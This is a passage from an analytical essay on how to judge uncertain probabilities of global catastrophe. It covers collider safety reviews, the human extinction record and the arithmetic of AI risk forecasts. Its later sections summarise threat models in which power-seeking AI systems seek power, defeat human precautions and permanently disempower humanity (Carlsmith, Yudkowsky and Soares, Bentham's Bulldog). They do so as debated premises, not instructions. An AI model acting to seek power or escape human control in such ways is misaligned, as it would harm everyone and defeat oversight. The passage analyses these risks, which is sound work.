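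The most promising reply is to concentrate on events that could happen soon and would settle the future permanently, such as an AI takeover. People may be able to foresee these without knowing everything that comes afterwards. But even precise probabilities might not be enough. Suppose a programme shifts 10 percentage points of probability from an AI takeover to a future under benevolent humans, and 1 point from a takeover to a future under malevolent humans. Let the takeover be worth 0, the benevolent future between 1 and 100, and the malevolent future between −1,000 and −1. Then:

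- worst case: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.9
- best case: 0.10 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1) = 9.99

We still can't say whether the programme helps, even though it is ten times as likely to bring about the good future as the terrible one.

The result depends on how wide the ranges are. If the malevolent future can't be worse than −5, the worst case becomes 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, and the programme has positive expected value across the whole range. So people who use this argument need to defend their extreme values, just as people who calculate expected values need to defend their best guesses, and it isn't obvious that either side can.

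The argument also gives no reason to switch from existential risk to malaria nets, because nets affect the far future too, in ways that are no easier to foresee. Some people respond by counting only the effects they can weigh, such as saving a child's life. That would favour nets, but the result depends on how the donor divides up the effects. A donor could equally count only one vast and happy future that the gift makes slightly less likely, and ignore everything else, including the child. Others conclude that the good of the whole universe can't guide anyone's choices, and that people should rely on values such as honesty and care for those close to them.

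This is a much bigger problem for Bostrom or for Greaves and MacAskill, who count lives over millions of years, than for Alexander or Nanda, who worry about the next few decades. People who want to prevent deaths in their own lifetimes don't have to know what will happen in the far future, but they still have to judge whether their work will backfire.

### Choices that nobody can postpone

A government that refuses to estimate the risk from AI still has to choose a policy, even if the policy is to do nothing. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to use imprecise, disputed probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, because they have nothing else. The title means that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

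Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. There had been too few trials to settle this with statistics. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had warned months earlier that the seals could fail. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to go ahead, but their managers overruled them.

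The story supports Price's claim that people can't wait for good statistics. It also shows that people can decide what to do without a precise figure. The engineers warned about cold seals, and they didn't need to know whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 20 to want a delay. But the engineers had designed the boosters, while AI researchers have not built a superintelligent machine. Price admits that expertise is less clear-cut for AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has the relevant expertise.

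Price also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify their probabilities. They don't object to companies and private funders using forecasts. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing the danger would be so harmful that the burden falls on those who want to set it aside.

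Both are partly right, because the evidence a policy needs depends on how much harm the policy would do. With eight billion lives at stake, a measure that would halve the risk of extinction from AI but do as much harm as 80,000 deaths is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.002%. The experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% are both far above that. If the same measure did as much harm as 80 million deaths, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 2%, which is between the two estimates. The choice would then depend on which group is right, which nobody knows.

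Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. A reader objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that restrictions would probably increase existential risk is also a claim about probability, and a policy that helps only if the risk is substantial might still be worth having.

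Another reader objected that AI risk has no natural baseline. Researchers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody deflects it, but AI companies already work on making their systems reliable in order to sell them. Two forecasters who both say "3%" may therefore be assuming quite different amounts of safety work, and a government needs to know what its own policy would add.

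### How much accuracy a decision needs

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that some uses of a probability require more accuracy than others. An insurer, or an official weighing costs against benefits, needs an accurate figure. Someone setting priorities may need to know only which of two catastrophes is more likely. Groups that want to work together can sometimes manage with less, such as an upper or lower limit that they all accept.

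Rowe and Beard argue that even a very vague estimate can be informative. One study they cite puts the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. If the probability stayed constant for a century, the total risk would be about 0.1% at the bottom of the range and over 99.9% at the top. Rowe and Beard conclude that a risk that might be so high deserves much more attention than one known to be low, though a policymaker might instead decide that nobody knows anything about the subject and move on.

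However, rankings are less reliable than they suggest. The superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear war was about seven times their median for engineered pathogens. Ord, who was estimating existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone, put the risk from engineered pathogens at about thirty times the risk from nuclear war. Both ranked AI first, so this disagreement would not affect a funder choosing only the largest risk, but it would affect one choosing the second largest.

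Whether an error changes a conclusion depends on how far apart the two figures being compared are. The table shows what would happen to some comparisons from the estimates already described if one of the two figures were wrong by a factor of ten.

| Conclusion | Margin | Survives a tenfold error? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI is likelier than a "planet killer" asteroid impact (superforecasters; Lewis) | At least 3,800 times | Yes |
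| Extinction from AI is likelier than extinction from nuclear war (superforecasters) | 5 times | No |
| AI safety beats malaria nets if there are 10¹⁴ future lives (Greaves and MacAskill) | 4,000 times | Yes |
| Malaria nets beat pandemic preparation if there are 10¹⁴ future lives (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1.25 times | No |
| AI safety beats GiveWell's charities, counting only people now alive (Lifland) | 12 times | Barely |
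| Animal welfare and AI safety are about equally good, counting only people now alive (Lifland) | 1.2 times | No |

The general claim that extinction deserves serious attention also holds if the estimates are much too high. If the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is ten times too high, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is still about three million. Price suggests using the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI. The superforecasters' estimate is 38,000 times that limit. A government that accepted the limit could act on the estimate even if it were a thousand times too high, because the risk would still exceed the limit.

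Conclusions about how much to spend mostly don't hold if the probability estimate is off by a factor of ten. A budget that is right for a 3% risk is probably far too large for a 0.3% risk, unless the return on each extra dollar falls very steeply. An error that large could also mean that a project that seems to just meet a safety limit actually exceeds it.

Errors in the same direction distort a comparison less than errors in opposite directions. If a forecaster exaggerates every risk tenfold, the ranking stays the same, but if they exaggerate one risk tenfold and understate another tenfold, the ratio between the two changes by a factor of a hundred. The tournament provides some evidence that a forecaster's errors run in the same direction, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and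 nuclear war.

The probabilities may also be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The two influenza estimates differed by a factor of over ten million, and the survey answers by nearly a million. Of the comparisons between AI safety and malaria nets, only Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate has a large enough margin to withstand errors of that size, and that is because it counts so many future lives. No margin helps if the work is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one. In that case, a larger number of possible future lives makes the work more harmful.

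## Judging very low probabilities

If a physicist puts the risk from an experiment at one in a billion, nearly any serious mistake in the reasoning means that the figure should be higher, because the true risk can be only slightly lower. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, by contrast, could be wrong in either direction.

Researchers who call an existential risk negligible usually rely on an argument, since they have no past disasters to count. Before the first atomic bomb tests, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They argued from well-established physics that the reaction would not sustain itself, but gave no probability. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had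 put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the physicists' analysis that could produce such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too high.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning is itself mistaken. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

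P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, which is the figure that the report supplies. Suppose that it is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. The total is just above Borel's threshold for probabilities worth considering, while the reported figure was far below it.

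The correction hardly matters when the reported risk is large, since adding one in a million to a risk of 10% makes no noticeable difference. It also matters little when the stakes are small, as with an extra one in a million chance of a house fire.

The chance of a serious flaw in the report may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Roughly 1–2% of the drug doses that hospital staff give are wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them. Writing on existential risk also contains arithmetic mistakes, one of which made a result of Bostrom's ten billion times too small.

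An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20–40 million years old, because physics at the time did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

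### The Brookhaven collider

The best-documented attempt to show that an experiment would not destroy the world concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. According to Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the alarm began in 1999, when readers of *Scientific American* wrote in to ask whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might create "strangelets", lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. He mentioned the worry that a strangelet might convert everything it touched into more of itself and called this implausible, but journalists focused more on the worry than on his reassurance.

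The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate. Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, identified four conditions for a strangelet disaster:

- Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm.
- The collider would have to be able to make such a lump.
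- The lump would have to have a negative charge, so that it attracted nuclei.

Theory counted against all four, and the committee thought this was enough to exclude the danger.

The committee also wanted evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon for about five billion years. The committee estimated that iron nuclei had hit iron in the lunar soil about 10²⁸ times with enough energy to be relevant, whereas the collider would produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have become a strangelet long ago.

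The margin is much smaller under more cautious assumptions. Suppose we count only collisions as energetic as the collider's, and assume that the collider would make one dangerous strangelet in ten years. The Moon would then have produced about 100 billion. But a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and would probably break up in the soil. The committee's most pessimistic figure is that one in ten million would survive, which leaves 10,000. If only nuclei as heavy as gold could make strangelets at these energies, the expected number of survivors falls to 0.1, which is too low for the Moon's survival to show that the collider is safe.

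The committee wrote that 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". It does rule out a collider that is *certain* to destroy the Earth, because the Moon's chance of surviving would then be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous strangelet, the expected number on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. Kent suspects that the committee overlooked this step. (Kent's own paper gave the figure as 1 in 5,000 until Johnson queried it.)

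Physicists working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found a more basic problem with the Moon argument. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that two beams meeting head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest, so it might survive where one made by a cosmic ray on the Moon would not. They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. This limits the chance that any one collision makes a slow strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the collider's risk was at most:

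10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year

A rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous strangelets a year gives 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, or one in 50 million. Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. But at the same rate, the expected total over that time is one dangerous strangelet, which means a 63% chance of at least one. Their result therefore does not rule out that the collider is quite likely to destroy the Earth over those 500 million years.

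In May 2000 the Brookhaven committee revised its review and acknowledged that the supernova bound also fails under certain pessimistic assumptions. Both groups agreed that the collider was safe, although they had found flaws in each other's evidence.

### Kent's objection

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, first posted his criticism in September 2000, after the machine had started. He asked how improbable a catastrophe has to be before an experiment may go ahead, and found that hardly anyone had tried to answer. His method was to multiply the bound by the world's population, then about six billion:

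2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths

So the evidence that sounded most reassuring was compatible with up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound in the Brookhaven committee's revised review, 1 in 100,000, was compatible with 60,000 expected deaths, and the bound of 1 in 10,000 in its first version with 600,000. Kent thought that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad, because most people are averse to risking a very large loss.

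Alvaro de Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. He would have been right if Kent had presented the 120 as a prediction, but a bound is the highest risk consistent with the evidence, and Kent says the true risk may be zero. Kent's test is whether people would still go ahead if they knew the risk equalled the bound. If they wouldn't, the bound alone doesn't justify the experiment, though other evidence might.

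Kent also compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste. Regulators required operators to keep reducing the risk of a serious accident until it was below one in a million a year, and such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. Assuming five deaths, an equally strict rule for an event that would kill six billion people would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The supernova bound is two million times higher. Including the roughly 10¹⁷ people who might live in the next billion years lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² a year.

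One objection is that these limits ignore the benefits of physics, which could include life-saving discoveries. Kent partly accepts this, but points out that the laboratories had called the risk negligible, and a risk that needs benefits to justify it is not negligible. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. The supernova bound narrowly fails even this test. Kent also doubts the test's principle, because nobody would excuse a factory that killed 10,000 people a year on the ground that everyone dies eventually.

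The Brookhaven committee responded by withdrawing its comforting descriptions of the bounds. The committee says in its revised review that it doesn't try to decide what risk is acceptable, and it relies mainly on the theoretical arguments. Kent agreed in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that the flaws he had found did not affect those arguments. He had shown that the cosmic-ray bounds were too weak to establish safety on their own, but not that the collider was dangerous.

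WSHU's *Brookhaven National Laboratory’s collider goes out with a bang* (2026) reports that the collider made its last run in February 2026, after 25 years and more than 300 trillion collisions. Its record doesn't show who was right about the risk, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been 1 in 10,000, and in some versions of the scenario a strangelet would take far longer than 25 years to consume the planet.

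### The Large Hadron Collider

The debate over CERN's much more powerful Large Hadron Collider was mainly about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the case for safety changed as physics did. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators could not make black holes. Advances in string theory then suggested that they might. In 2003 a CERN group answered that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts. Critics asked whether it was wise to stake the planet on this prediction, especially as some physicists were proposing to use colliders to test whether Hawking radiation was real.

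In 2008 two physicists, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, published a study that didn't depend on evaporation alone. It has three parts, and each is meant to hold if the one before it fails:

- Several different theories imply that small black holes decay quickly.
- If they don't decay, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth is still here.
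- If they are both stable and neutral, either they grow too slowly to consume the Earth within its natural lifetime, or they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see are very old.

Ellis, Giudice and colleagues drew a similar conclusion for CERN in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). Cosmic rays strike the Earth and other bodies with more energy than the collider produces, and these bodies have survived.

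Ord and colleagues praised the three-part study but didn't think it settled the question. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster would then have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the final word.

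There is reason to think that experts miss things, and the supernova bound depends on a chain of about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole chain has about a 0.3% chance of failing, more than a million times the calculated annual risk. This comparison is a little unfair, because the argument could be wrong without a disaster happening. Possible errors would contribute more risk than the calculation itself only if the chance of disaster after a failure were above roughly 7 in 10 million.

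Their other example is a flaw that went unnoticed for five years. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) pointed out that people can exist only where no catastrophe has killed them, so the Earth's survival is consistent with a universe in which most planets are destroyed and ours has been extraordinarily lucky. This observer selection effect is a particular problem for "vacuum decay", in which empty space changes state and destroys everything in its path at the speed of light, because nobody could see that happen elsewhere and survive. Exploding stars are better evidence, since astronomers would live to see them.

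Tegmark and Bostrom tried to remove the effect by using the Earth's age. They argued that if catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. From this they derived a limit of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from accelerators. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their argument contains a fundamental error. If planets are destroyed at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time doesn't depend on when it formed. The argument works only for catastrophes that also stop new planets from forming, which strangelets wouldn't do. Ord and colleagues present Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 paper as having corrected the flaw in the Brookhaven case, but Kent disputed that correction.

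They mainly advise seeking several independent arguments. If three arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. The three parts of the black hole study probably aren't independent, because a serious mistake about gravity could undermine all of them. Kent makes the same point about strangelets, where the cosmic-ray bounds rely on some of the theory they are meant to support.

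They also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that two teams criticise each other's work, one looking for ways the experiment could cause a disaster and the other assessing the risk impartially. This could counter the temptation to reach the answer everyone wants. John Ellis, who worked on CERN's review, said in 2010 that its result had been a "foregone conclusion". Courts didn't provide outside scrutiny either. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) found that no lawsuit against the collider had got past questions of jurisdiction to the evidence.

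### Humanity's survival record

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses hardly any theory to limit how high the extinction risk from natural dangers could be. It relies only on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The argument covers asteroids, volcanoes and undiscovered natural hazards, because our ancestors faced those too.

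Suppose that the risk of natural extinction is a constant μ per year. The probability of surviving for t years is then e^(−μt). To find the rate at which 200,000 years of survival would be a one in a million fluke, set this equal to 10⁻⁶:

e^(−200,000μ) = 10⁻⁶

μ = 13.8 ÷ 200,000 = 0.000069

That is roughly 1 in 14,000 a year. Any higher rate would make our survival even more surprising. If a 1 in 10 fluke is enough to count against a rate, the bound is tighter. It is also tighter if the record begins earlier:

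| Length of record | Annual rate that makes survival a 1 in 10 fluke | Annual rate that makes survival a one in a million fluke |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (oldest securely modern fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are again bounds, not estimates. A rate of 1 in 14,000 a year is about 0.7% a century, but the true rate could be thousands of times lower. The calculation also doesn't show that a higher rate has only a one in a million chance of being correct, because that chance depends partly on how plausible the rate was to begin with. But someone would need an extremely strong prior reason to believe in a higher rate.

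The bound doesn't cover new technologies, because our ancestors were never exposed to them. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so the same calculation excludes only annual extinction risks above about 3%, even if we exclude any risk that would have given us less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long. A machine that nobody has built yet has no record at all. Modern conditions can also make a natural danger worse. For example, aeroplanes can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one valley.

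Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that man-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, though they admit this is much more speculative. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the weakest upper bound on the annual risk of natural extinction. Kennedy's estimate and the 1 in 1,000 figure are both guesses.

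Observer selection might weaken the argument. Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can study its record, so perhaps every such species finds a long one. The paper tests this with several models. In the simplest, the step that leads to science can happen by chance at any time, which raises the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 53,000 at worst. The effect is small because, if extinction were very likely each year, nearly all of the few species that developed science would have done so early, and their records would be shorter than 200,000 years.

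The argument fails if developing science takes a fixed and very long time. If it always takes 190,000 years, for example, every species that can ask the question has survived at least that long, and only the last 10,000 years count as evidence. This weakens the bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 4,300. The authors think a fixed delay is implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour such as artwork appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

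Other species provide a check on these bounds, since their extinction would not have prevented anyone from studying the fossils. Typical estimates for mammals are below two extinctions per million species per year, and species closely related to humans lasted a median of 620,000 to 970,000 years. Both are well within the bounds. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions occur every 17,000 years, which looks too frequent to fit the bounds, but such eruptions don't necessarily threaten the whole species. People in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years.

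### What the formula leaves open

We can estimate the probability of a disaster from the survival record without imagining how it would happen. The argument-failure formula doesn't give such an estimate for new dangers, because it requires the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, and often nobody knows that probability.

The estimated risk of a strangelet disaster depends heavily on how likely a physicist judges its four conditions to be. Suppose the cosmic-ray argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the physicist has to rely on theory. If the four conditions are independent and each has a 1 in 10 chance of being met, the overall risk is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, or 800 expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk is 10⁻¹⁵, or less than 0.00001 expected deaths.

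Ord and colleagues' claim that it would be bold to go below 0.15% for the Large Hadron Collider is therefore less well supported. They may be right that nobody had justified a lower figure, but the same was true of higher figures. As Karnofsky warns, being unsure of a probability is no reason to make it moderately large.

If people ignored this warning, every absurd danger would look serious. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If someone thought the argument that it won't had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, they would put the risk at one in a million per pencil. People drop so many pencils that, at that rate, the world would have ended long ago. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so *not* dropping one is just as likely to cause it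 and the two possibilities cancel out. The point about mechanisms is more convincing than the claim that the possibilities cancel out exactly, for which they give no evidence.

They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should take safety reports at face value. The one in a billion risk in their example then becomes:

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

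This is still a hundred times the reported figure. But it depends on one in a million being the right answer if they are correct, and that figure came from assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster after a flaw.

Some very low probability estimates deserve confidence because people can check them against many past events. Lottery operators can check odds of one in many millions against thousands of draws, and asteroid researchers can check their models against the many small impacts. Physicists had no smaller disasters to check the strangelet calculations against, so a mistake in them would have been much harder to notice.

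## Judging very high probabilities

If someone puts the risk of extinction at 99%, a serious mistake in their reasoning nearly always means that the figure should come down, because the true risk can be only slightly higher but could be far lower. The opposite is true for a physicist who puts the risk at one in a billion. Some researchers still think that catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with present methods. Others share most of their worries but put the risk at a few per cent. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about AI itself, but some comes from how people set out the argument.

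### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the danger into six claims about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier claims are true:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power over people would help them carry those plans out: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
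- It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

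Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't satisfy every premise, such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He warns that the numbers are unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also notes that he mostly discusses the subject with people already worried about it.

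In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five numbers is enough to raise the result from 5% to 12%. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain, and keeps his other numbers, gets about 10%.

### Catastrophe as the default

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that catastrophe will happen unless something prevents it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog summarises their case in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* as follows. Evolution gave people drives, such as the desire for sex, that led them to have many children, but clever people found ways to satisfy those drives without having children. Training, they argue, will likewise give an AI goals that only roughly match what its developers wanted. A superintelligent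 AI will then find better ways to pursue those goals, and for almost any goal, humans are a nuisance because they might interfere and they use resources that the AI could use.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose a contest with AI about as surely as a person loses at chess to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without predicting its moves. Similarly, an account of how AI would defeat humanity doesn't have to get each step right, which is why they need few numbers.

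Their claim is also conditional. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who defends the book in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, says its thesis is about what happens if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not how confident readers should be. Whether humanity will build it soon is a separate and harder question. Harms says the authors' pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, and that a non-expert who finishes one short book equally pessimistic is probably making a mistake. This is fair, but it means an outsider can't check much of what the authors' confidence is based on.

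The chess comparison also assumes that nobody can do anything to the opponent before the game. Developers build and test AI systems and can refuse to release them, so anyone making the argument has to show that these precautions will fail. Some researchers have tried to prove theorems showing that capable agents tend to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes what such theorems establish.

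Bentham's Bulldog lists five ways in which humanity might escape, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed:

| Way out | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% |
| Researchers find better methods that do | 70% |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% |
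| The AI can't defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

He puts the chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at about another 8%.

The two sides disagree about the evidence on each of these points. On the near miss, for example, Soares has argued that COVID was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and that governments still didn't ban the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, after which countries turned away from nuclear power. If Bentham's Bulldog accepted Soares's view and cut his 60% to 10%, his total would rise only from 2.6% to 5.8%.

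No single concession brings him close to certainty. To be 95% sure of catastrophe, a person who uses his list has to be about 99% sure, on average, that each of the five ways out will fail. That is hard to believe if the five are separate questions, but much easier if one fact decides most of them, for instance that people can't control anything much cleverer than themselves.

### The multiple stage fallacy

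Yudkowsky thinks long lists like these mislead people. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%.

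By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied 75%. This gap is better evidence that 2% was wrong than Trump's victory, which could have happened even if 2% was right.

Arbital describes several mistakes that make people underestimate the probability of an outcome when they split it into stages and multiply the probabilities. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the early stages have gone well. They forget there may be other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding stages.

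The first mistake, ignoring what passing earlier stages implies about later ones, is the hardest to notice. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong, in which case he passes each of six stages with probability 0.9, and a 90% chance of being weak, in which case he passes each with probability 0.3. His chance of passing the first stage is 36%. Someone who uses 36% for every stage gets a 0.2% chance of passing all six. But a candidate who has passed four stages is 90% likely to be strong, so his chance of passing the fifth is 84%. The correct chance of passing all six is about 5.4%, roughly 25 times higher.

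Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that a person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will say something near 50% at each step, which gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them, and Soares suspects that the method produced much of it. Soares's own figures for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he went through the six steps, he got 69%. The longer list lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was on guard against the effect.

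Carlsmith had tried to check for this with a three-step version, which gives 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. If the result depended on the number of steps, it should have risen. But the check is weak because he wrote the short version after getting used to the long one and tried to make the two agree.

Carlsmith's better reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of those events. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how much it requires. He thinks that the arrival of AI, the difficulty of making it safe and humanity's failure to cope are separate matters, and that a reasonable person can doubt each one separately. If a common cause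 links them, the forecaster should make that cause a premise. The common causes he suggests include very rapid progress in AI, general government incompetence and, half seriously, Yudkowsky being right about things in general.

Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics as a particularly bad case. Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up, and he says he wanted the answer to be yes. He admits one mistake, which he later corrected. His first version had so many categories for unspecified problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

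Kaufman's best evidence is that businesses routinely estimate sales this way, by working out what share of people get through each step toward a purchase, and do better than by guessing the total. But Carlsmith can't measure the probability of any of his steps the way a business can measure how many customers it loses at each one.

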